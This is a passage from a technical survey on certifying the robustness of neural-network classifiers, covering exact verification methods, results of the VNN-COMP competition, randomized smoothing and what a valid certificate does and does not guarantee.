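| 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | yes | 0.15 | −0.1 | no |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.05 | yes | 0.125 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0.0875 | −0.025 | no | 0.1125 | 0.05 | yes |

After four tests the certified radii are 0.075 and 0.1125, and further tests bring them arbitrarily close to 0.083 and 0.125. The search can stop at any time, because each yes proves robustness at the ε tested. A test that runs out of time counts as a no. If the certifier is complete and finishes every test, the true robustness radius lies between the largest ε with a yes and the smallest with a no.

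### Why exact certification is hard

Exact certification of ReLU networks is NP-hard because such networks can encode 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A certifier that was complete and fast on every network would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which would imply that P = NP.

To translate a puzzle into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). These inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. The margin is a sum of two kinds of terms:

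- For the clause "A or not B or C", the term ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each variable, the term ReLU(A) − 2 · ReLU(A − 0.5) is 0 if A is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

No term is negative, so the margin reaches zero only at an input that satisfies every clause. Proving that the margin stays positive therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

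Ladner and colleagues include 100 problems of this type, with up to 100 variables, to test whether certifiers give correct answers. The hardness result concerns the worst case, but when ε is small, most units in a trained network may be stable, and only the unstable ones make the search difficult.

### Mixed-integer programming

One exact method hands the whole problem to a general optimisation program, called a solver. For each unstable unit with input z and output y, it adds a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and four constraints:

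y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if a = 0, they force y to be 0. Stable units don't need the variable a. The solver takes the weights, the input, ε and the limits l and u, and searches for the lowest possible margin. If that margin is positive, the prediction has a certificate. If not, the solution includes a perturbed input with a margin of zero or below.

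Tight limits from linear bounds help the solver by leaving fewer unstable units and tighter constraints on the rest. If the solver runs out of time, it still has a proven lower limit on the margin. If that limit is positive, it is enough for a certificate; otherwise the result is unknown.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies linear bounds to smaller and smaller cases. If the first bound is not positive, the certifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. The unit is linear within each case, so the bounds become tighter. The certifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot yet prove.

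In the example with one input, splitting on ReLU(x) is enough:

- **x ≤ 0.** Both units are off, and the margin is 0.6.
- **x ≥ 0.** The first unit equals x. With a slope of 0.5 for the second, the lower bound is 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, which proves robustness, and the second is the true minimum. In this example, the split cuts the input range in two. For units deeper in a network, the condition that a unit is on or off has no such simple form. β-CROWN adds that condition to the linear bound with an adjustable weight, so the fast backward substitution still works.

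Each further split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable units can produce up to about a billion cases. For networks with few inputs, some certifiers divide the input ranges instead. α,β-CROWN, the leading program, combines optimised slopes, branch and bound, and constraints that exclude impossible combinations of units. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming.

### GeoCert and exact radii

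GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in 2019, finds the exact robustness radius without bisection. It uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one.

The algorithm starts in the region that contains the input and lists the distance from the input to each side of the region and to any decision boundary inside it. It then takes the nearest item on the list. If this is a side, the algorithm crosses into the neighbouring region and adds that region's sides and decision boundaries to the list. If it is a decision boundary, its distance is the robustness radius. No decision boundary can be closer, because a straight line from the input to a closer one would cross only sides that are closer still, and the algorithm would already have crossed them.

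For the input (1.0, 0.5) in the earlier example, the region's sides are at ℓ∞ distances of 0.25 and 0.75, where h₁ and h₂ switch off. The decision boundary is at 0.125, so GeoCert stops without leaving the first region. If GeoCert is stopped before it reaches the decision boundary, the distance it has reached is still a certified radius. The number of regions limits the method to small networks or small radii.

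### Semidefinite and doubly non-negative relaxations

Branch and bound makes up for loose linear bounds by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Another approach is a tighter relaxation (a simplified problem that allows some combinations of values the network can never produce). *(DNN)²*, by Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), compares several relaxations.

Three conditions together define the output y of a ReLU with input z: y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y · (y − z) = 0. The last is difficult because it multiplies unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two unknowns with a new unknown, an entry in a matrix Z, so that all the conditions become linear in Z. For actual network values, Z equals vvᵀ for a single list of numbers v. The relaxation requires only that Z be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀZw is never negative for any vector w. Solvers can find the lowest margin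 under this weaker condition in polynomial time, and it is a valid lower bound on the network's true margin.

The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of Z to be at least zero. Zhang and colleagues write the network in terms of quantities that are never negative, such as y and y − z, so their products cannot be negative either. The standard semidefinite relaxation omits this condition, so it allows more impossible combinations. In Zhang and colleagues' example, which uses the same two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), adding the condition gives a strictly smaller set of possible values. Requiring Z to have a factorisation without negative entries is an even stronger condition, which makes the formulation exact but again NP-hard.

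This method is hard to apply to large networks because the number of unknowns in the matrix Z grows with the square of the number of units, and each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of Z's dimension. In one test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units each. Zhang and colleagues instead write Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of units.

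The factorised problem can have several local minima. A minimum that is only local may lie above the true lower bound, and a certificate that relied on it could be false, which is a risk that linear bounds do not have. The researchers therefore added a second computation that searches for a proof that the minimum is global.

On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. Across network shapes, it found the global minimum of the relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, and the second computation never classified a non-global minimum as global. However, this second computation currently requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original one, so the method cannot yet produce certificates quickly. The tightness tests used very small networks with random weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation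 stays tight for larger, trained ones.

### Results of the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these programs every year since 2020. The organisers run all entries on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A program solves it by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, which for robustness is a perturbation that changes the predicted class. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

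The 2026 regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Results differ greatly between problems, which the overall share does not show. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets, with average time limits for the digit, street-number and object classifiers and for VGG-16.

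| Problems | Parameters | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Digit, street-number and object classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
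| Tiny-ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to certify. The transformers are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the certifier could not settle 77 of their 200 instances at ε = 1/255. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large, but some of its instances allow changes to only one pixel. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they found counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a wrong proof there.

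Networks trained for certification can also be hard to certify exactly. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and on 14% of the images for one network. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66% at ε = 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. For the competition, the designers selected 60 instances across all levels of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them within time limits that averaged six minutes.

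### Certifying within a control cycle

A controller that issues ten commands per second has 100 milliseconds for each. In the competition, on a machine with a data-centre graphics processor, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to prove a property of the small aircraft networks, not counting start-up. Most proofs for the CIFAR-100 networks took 19 to 25 seconds. These proofs took about 20 and 200 times as long as the controller has for each command.

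The times probably overstate the delay for a typical input. Teams earned no extra points for speed, so they had little reason to save time. The CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and transformer sets also excluded instances that plain CROWN or a similar method could prove, and a deployed certifier would meet many such easy cases. But a faster average would not be enough for a controller, because the time branch and bound needs varies greatly between inputs. Some CIFAR-100 proofs took under three seconds, while other instances were still unresolved after 100 seconds.

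A system with a fixed deadline can instead run a fixed amount of bound computation and abstain if the resulting bound is not positive. The competition gives some indication of how many proofs this would lose. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It produced 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved for a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 for the aircraft networks. SuperSimple has not been tested as a real-time system either, and its proofs for the digit classifiers mostly took about 18 seconds on a machine without a graphics processor.

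Bisection multiplies the delay because it takes eight tests to narrow a radius from a range of 0.2 to within 0.001. A gate that needs only a yes or no at the disturbance bound should therefore run a single test at that bound. Slow exact methods remain useful before deployment, when they can measure how often a faster certifier abstains on robust predictions, or certify whole regions of inputs, as researchers have done for power grids.

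### Variation between training runs

Measurements made before deployment apply only to the network measured. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) tested how much certification changes when only the random seed differs, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten on images of the surface of Mars, labelled by whether they show frost. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. They ran α,β-CROWN on every network under the ℓ∞ norm, using the same 100 test images for all ten networks trained on a dataset and a limit of five minutes per image. They also split the images in half and checked whether networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other.

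| Images | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

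The digit networks had nearly identical accuracy (standard deviation 0.057 percentage points), but the share of images with certificates differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst networks. Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest improvements in eleven papers on certified robustness, which ranged from about 2 to 10 points. None of those papers reported confidence intervals.

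That comparison is weaker than it looks. Le and Cao trained their networks only for accuracy, whereas many of the eleven papers concern training methods meant to produce certificates, and such training may reduce the variation. They also chose values of ε around which the average network goes from mostly certified to mostly uncertified, so a small difference in typical radius changes the result for many images. These radii were less than a tenth of the 0.1 at which Raghunathan and colleagues had certified digits. Because a timeout counts as a failure, part of the spread may reflect how hard the networks were to analyse.

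Le and Cao also warn against picking the seed with the most certificates, since its advantage may not hold on new images. The advantage did hold for digits, and the frost results were mixed, but ten networks and 50 images per half give only a rough estimate. An engineer can choose a network this way if a fresh set of images confirms the result. The variation between seeds does not invalidate any certificate, because each certificate applies to a specific network. Retraining with the same data and settings can change how often a certifier abstains, even if accuracy stays the same, so engineers need to measure the abstention rate again after every retraining.

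## Certificates from repeated predictions under random noise

Lipschitz certifiers and formal verification analyse a network's weights, which limits the size and type of network they can handle. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works with any classifier. However, it certifies a modified version of that classifier, each certificate takes thousands of runs, and each has a small probability of being false.

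### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, here called the base network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when its input contains random noise:

g(x) = arg max_c P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is Gaussian, which means that every input value receives its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

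R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler radius is also valid:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), if p_A is above 1/2.

If σ is 0.5 and the base network predicts "clear" for 90% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This certificate covers g, not f. The base network f may predict a different class from g when run once on the original input, and a perturbation far smaller than R may change its prediction. A system that relies on the radius must therefore output the class that wins the vote.

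### Why Gaussian noise gives a Euclidean radius

The noisy copies of an input form a cloud around it, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud. The probability p_A is the share of the original cloud that lies where f predicts class A. Because p_A does not determine where that region is, the proof assumes the case in which the shift reduces this share the most, which is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ with the cloud moving out of class A's side.

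For class A to have a share of p_A, this boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The perturbation moves the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations toward it, which leaves class A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This exceeds one half whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation and can lower the share of "clear" from 90% to 61%, so the prediction is still "clear". Only the perturbation's Euclidean length matters because a Gaussian cloud has the same spread in every direction.

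A linear classifier with two classes is itself the worst case that the formula allows for, so the formula gives its true radius. The two-sensor classifier, for example, had a radius of exactly 1. With σ = 0.5, its boundary is two standard deviations from the input, so 97.7% of noisy copies are classified as "clear" and the formula gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The theorem can also be read as a Lipschitz bound. For any base network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore limits the rate of change without the special layers or training that other networks need to do so. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the same information, because for any longer perturbation, there is a base network with the same two probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes.

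### Sampling and the error probability

No formula gives p_A for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. It takes the base network, the input, σ, two sample counts and an error probability α, and proceeds as follows:

1. **Choose the class.** Run the network on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class.
2. **Count the votes.** Run the network on many new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often it predicts that class.
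3. **Bound the probability.** Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count. The standard Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α.
4. **Decide.** If the bound is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and σΦ⁻¹(bound) as the certified radius.

The second step needs new samples because the winner of the first batch may owe its place partly to luck in that batch.

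The error probability α applies to every input separately, including one chosen by an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise. At α = 0.001, each run has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a false certificate, but the chance of at least one false certificate grows over a long series of commands.

Even when the vote is unanimous, p_A may be less than 1. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p_A in this case is α^(1/n), the value of p for which pⁿ = α. The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

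| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The number of samples therefore limits the radius, even for a network that predicts the same class everywhere, and it also determines the delay. On the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used, one sample for an ImageNet photograph took about 1.1 milliseconds. A controller with 100 milliseconds per command could draw about 90 samples, which limits the radius to about 0.72.

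Extra samples help most when the vote is nearly unanimous. If 1% of noisy copies get another class, 100,000 samples give a radius of 1.15, and no number of samples can raise it above 1.16. Lowering the error probability α reduces the radius only slightly. When all 100,000 samples agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82.

A system that needs only g's prediction, without a radius, can use fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues obtained ImageNet predictions in 0.15 seconds with 100 samples. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which leaves g's prediction unchanged but brings the vote so close to a tie that the system may abstain.

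### Noise level and accuracy

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also obscures the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and three noise levels. The last five columns of the table give certified accuracy.

| σ | Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
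| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 7.3% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certified radius. With 10,000 samples, no radius can exceed about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second.

The theorem holds for any base network, but if the network was trained without noisy images, its predictions vary widely under noise and the certified radii are tiny. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 41.4% for a network trained on noisy images and 0.8% for one without such training.

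An alternative is to remove the noise before classification, usually with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to predict the noise in a picture. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base network f, so it still holds when f is the denoiser followed by the classifier. But the denoiser's estimate of the noise is never perfect, and the cleaned images differ from the images the classifier was trained on.

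Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the worst of these errors. Their program draws random noise for a training image, adjusts the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and trains the classifier on the result. The table compares certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1.0, using the best noise level for each radius.

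| Base network | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% |
| Denoiser and unmodified classifier | 45.2% | 23.0% | 62% | 54% |
| Denoiser and classifier trained on denoised images | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 59% |
| Denoiser and classifier trained on worst-case noise | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% |

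The last three rows use 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. With so few images, the ImageNet figures are uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, which is more than the gain from worst-case noise. The progress since 2019 is much larger than this uncertainty, but part of it comes from bigger networks. The ImageNet denoiser alone has 552 million parameters and must run for every sample.

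At a radius of 1.0, the 64% is also far above the 22.4% that LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, certifies on ImageNet with a single run and no sampling error.

### Large ℓ∞ radii

Smoothing is much weaker against perturbations that change every pixel slightly. If each of d input values changes by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. To cover all perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of ε, a certificate therefore needs an ℓ2 radius of ε√d.

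An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Since the square root of 150,528 is 388, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or 0.0026, which is two thirds of one brightness step. Covering eight steps would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if 100,000 samples all agreed, certifying that radius would require σ = 3.2, more than three times the entire brightness range.

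A better proof from the same vote shares would not help, because Cohen and colleagues showed that the region these shares guarantee is exactly the ℓ2 ball. Higher resolution does not help either. Larger images tolerate more noise, since averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise by four, but an image four times as wide and high also has a √d four times as large, which cancels the gain.

On CIFAR-10, eight brightness steps correspond to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested at fixed noise levels certified at most 7.3% of images at about that radius, while the best network trained for formal verification reached 35%.

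### Noise chosen for each input

The best noise level σ differs between images, but a system cannot simply choose σ separately for each input. If a perturbation changes the chosen σ, the system switches to a different smoothed classifier, and the theorem only applies when the classifier stays the same.

Dual Randomized Smoothing solves this with a second certificate. One network selects σ from a short list, and this selection is smoothed and certified to stay the same within a radius R_σ. The classifier then uses that σ and has its own certified radius R_c. The prediction is constant within the smaller of the two radii. Each stage may use half of the permitted error probability, so the total stays at α.

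With the list 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the method certified 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 28.5% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, the figures were 48.0% and 41.0%. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

Fixed noise is a stronger baseline. A constant σ of 0.5 certified 38.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.4% on ImageNet at the same radii, without the additional training that the adaptive system received. However, its certified radius is capped at 1.6. At a radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10, the adaptive system certified 8.8%, more than any of the three fixed levels. The adaptive method therefore suits a system that needs both small and large radii. An engineer who already knows the disturbance bound can often do better by choosing one σ for it.

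### Neighbouring certificates and discarded samples

Certifying a larger radius than the theorem gives requires information beyond the vote at x. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses votes at nearby points. If a neighbour at distance 0.2 has the same class and a certified radius of 1.0, no input within 0.8 of x can have another class, which is an improvement if the certificate at x itself is only 0.7. A search for such neighbours enlarged the radius for more than 80% of Tiny-ImageNet images, by 5% on average. The gain is small for the extra computation, since every neighbour the search tries needs its own samples.

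Other systems discard some of the noisy copies, such as those that violate a physical constraint or leave the network unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can produce false certificates. Suppose a filter discards nine in every ten copies and the network assigns 90% of the rest to the same class. Putting 0.9 into the formula is wrong because only 9% of all copies both passed the filter and received that class. A perturbation also changes how many copies pass the filter, which the theorem does not account for.

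One of their examples has a single input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy values below −1, which belong to class 0, and above 1, which belong to class 1. By symmetry, the decision boundary is at zero. At the input −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. The true distance to the boundary is 0.1, so this certificate is false.

The fix is to count votes as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones. Class 0 then has a share of Φ(−0.9) = 18.4% and class 1 a share of Φ(−1.1) = 13.6%, so the two-class formula gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, which is exact. The fix does not change the filtered classifier or require more runs of the network. If the retained region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the usual formula is already sound.

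Counting all copies is always sound but can be conservative, so Khilji and colleagues derive a second radius for filters that limit the spread of the retained copies, as measured by their covariance. In an example with two narrow retained bands, the boundary lies 0.1 away. The repaired count certifies 0.041 and the covariance method 0.095, while the unsound formula gives 0.119. The covariance method also certified more images than the repaired count on a trained image classifier with such a filter. It requires a proof that the spread stays limited for every shifted cloud within reach, so it does not apply to arbitrary filters.

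### Replacing the noisy runs with an approximation

Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, avoids most of the cost by running the network on the original input only. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the network's internal features for x and how fast they change with each input value.
2. Treat the network as linear around x, so that Gaussian noise in the input produces Gaussian noise in the class scores.
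3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities, with a known formula called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class comes first, and compute the bound and the radius as usual.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network. Certification took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the certification time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. The reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.1% at a radius of 0.5 for a network trained without noise.

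There is good reason to doubt that these radii are certificates. The confidence bound covers only the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, and the algorithm does not reduce the radius to allow for errors in the second and third steps. Lin and colleagues prove that the third step is accurate when the scores vary little, but their proof does not cover the linear approximation. That approximation is doubtful at σ = 0.5, where the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 norm of 28.

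The paper's own comparison suggests that the method's approximation error is large. The method reports that the correct class has a majority under noise for 85.4% of test images. Direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies, on a network also trained without noise, confirmed such a majority for only 8.4%. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 77 points. The radii are better treated as fast estimates until the method accounts for this error.

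### Proxy certificates and marginal guarantees

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the computation by accepting a guarantee they acknowledge is weaker. Their proxy certificate uses a single noisy copy of the input instead of a vote over many. The system approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class on that copy exceeds a threshold λ.

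To set the threshold λ, engineers collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those they expect in service and run the full sampling certifier on each. Only inputs that this certifier fails to certify can receive a false approval. The program then chooses the lowest λ at which few of the inputs are both uncertified and approved.

The permitted share has to be lower than the target α, because an attacker can also raise the score on the noisy copy. For a radius r, the smoothing theorem gives the corrected share as Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.083% at 0.75. A set of at most 500 inputs, with one noisy copy each, is too small to establish the last figure, which is less than one in 1,200. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration input, but still only one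 copy of each input in service. On a larger ImageNet network, with 20,000 copies per calibration input, this variant approved 38.9% of images at a radius of 0.75, while the sampling certifier certified 59.8%.

The table shows the results of the basic version, with one copy per calibration input, for a standard ImageNet classifier. The sampling certifier used 2,000 runs per image.

| Radius | Images certified by sampling | Images approved by proxy | Measured error of proxy |
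|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

The approval takes one run of the network, and a vote among 50 noisy copies decides the prediction, so the total is 51 runs, about 39 times fewer than with sampling. The system can send rejected inputs to the sampling certifier. At a radius of 0.14, this raised the share approved to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

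The proxy's guarantee is marginal, which means that it holds on average over inputs. For any attack limited to radius r,

P(the system approves, and the perturbation has changed the prediction) ≤ α.

The probability is an average over the clean inputs that the system will meet, the choice of calibration inputs and the random noise. At α = 5%, it promises that false approvals will make up at most 5% of all inputs on average. It is weaker than a guarantee for each input in several ways:

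- **Errors can concentrate.** If one class makes up 3% of inputs, the system could falsely approve every one of them and still meet the 5% limit. With sampling, the 0.1% limit applies to each of those inputs.
- **The share refers to all inputs, not to approvals.** If the system approves 29% of inputs and 5% of all inputs are false approvals, 17% of its approvals are false.
- **The calibration inputs matter.** A particular calibration set can lead to an error rate above α, although the average over possible sets cannot.
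- **Conditions must stay the same.** The clean inputs in service must come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. An attacker may perturb them but may not choose which ones arrive.

Marginal guarantees also differ in whether they cover attacked inputs. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares in one run. It then subtracts a fixed correction, calculated from calibration inputs, and applies the usual radius formula. On four image datasets, this certified nearly as many images as 10,000 samples did, within 0.84 percentage points. But in the main results, the correction may be too small for up to a quarter of inputs.

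The guarantee also assumes that the input the system receives resembles the calibration inputs. An input that an attacker has already altered does not meet this condition, and the attacker could target the second network directly. The proxy of Zargarbashi and colleagues does cover altered inputs, because its corrected threshold allows for the perturbation. They recommend it for work that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness or deciding which inputs need the full certifier.

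## What a valid certificate guarantees and what it leaves out

Unlike a proxy certificate, an ordinary certificate holds for the single input the system received. If noise or an attacker has already altered that input, a correct certificate still proves that the classifier would predict the same class for the clean original, provided the alteration was small enough to fall within the certified range. The certificate does not prove that the predicted class is correct.

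### Inputs altered before they arrive

Because distance is symmetric, a certificate with radius r at the received input x′ also covers the clean input x if the alteration was smaller than r. Both inputs then get the same class.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a classifier answers only when it can certify its prediction at the disturbance bound ε, then no alteration within ε has changed any prediction it gives.

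The two-sensor classifier predicts "clear" at the readings (1, 0.5), with a certified radius of 1. If noise can move the readings by at most 0.4, the clean readings would also have given "clear". Their robustness radius would be at least 0.6, because a point at distance s from the measured input x′ has a radius of at least r − s, where r is the certified radius at x′. The designers must supply the limit of 0.4, since the certifier cannot measure how far an input has moved.

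An attacker who stays within ε cannot change a certified prediction unnoticed, but can make the system abstain. If ε is 0.6 and an input has a radius of 1, a push of 0.5 toward the decision boundary leaves a radius of 0.5, which is too small to certify. A Lipschitz certifier with stored constants is sure to still certify an input after any push of up to ε only if the clean input has a certified radius of at least 2ε. LipNeXt, for example, had a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 73.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 58.8% at 0.28. With a disturbance bound of 0.14, only the 58.8% are sure to keep their certificates under attack.

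### Certified but wrong predictions

A classifier can assign the same wrong class to the clean input and the received input. If a blocked path produces the readings (1, 0.5), the two-sensor classifier still certifies "clear" with a radius of 1.

An alteration larger than the radius can also lead to a certificate for the wrong class. Suppose the clean readings are (−0.5, −0.5), which the classifier correctly labels "blocked" with a radius of 0.7. An attacker who adds (1.5, 1), an alteration of length 1.8, turns them into (1, 0.5), where the certificate for "clear" is valid with a radius of 1. No alteration shorter than 1.7 could have led to a "clear" certificate with that radius, because the ball of radius 0.7 around the clean input and the ball of radius 1 around the altered one belong to different classes and cannot overlap.

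Large alterations to an input can be hard to notice, and a large certified radius does not show that an input is unaltered. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images beyond the certified radius while keeping them natural-looking, and obtained valid certificates for the wrong classes. On average, the altered images had larger certified radii than the originals on CIFAR-10 and similar or smaller ones on ImageNet.

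Theorem 1 in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) states that a certificate of size ε at an input x may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence alone does not show whether someone has attacked x. The certified distance may separate a clean input from an adversarial example, or an adversarial example from either the correct class or another wrong class.

One example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. These certificates are all true, because the most likely class never changes. But if there are ten equally common classes, the classifier is right only 10% of the time. Its low certified accuracy on labelled data would reveal the problem.

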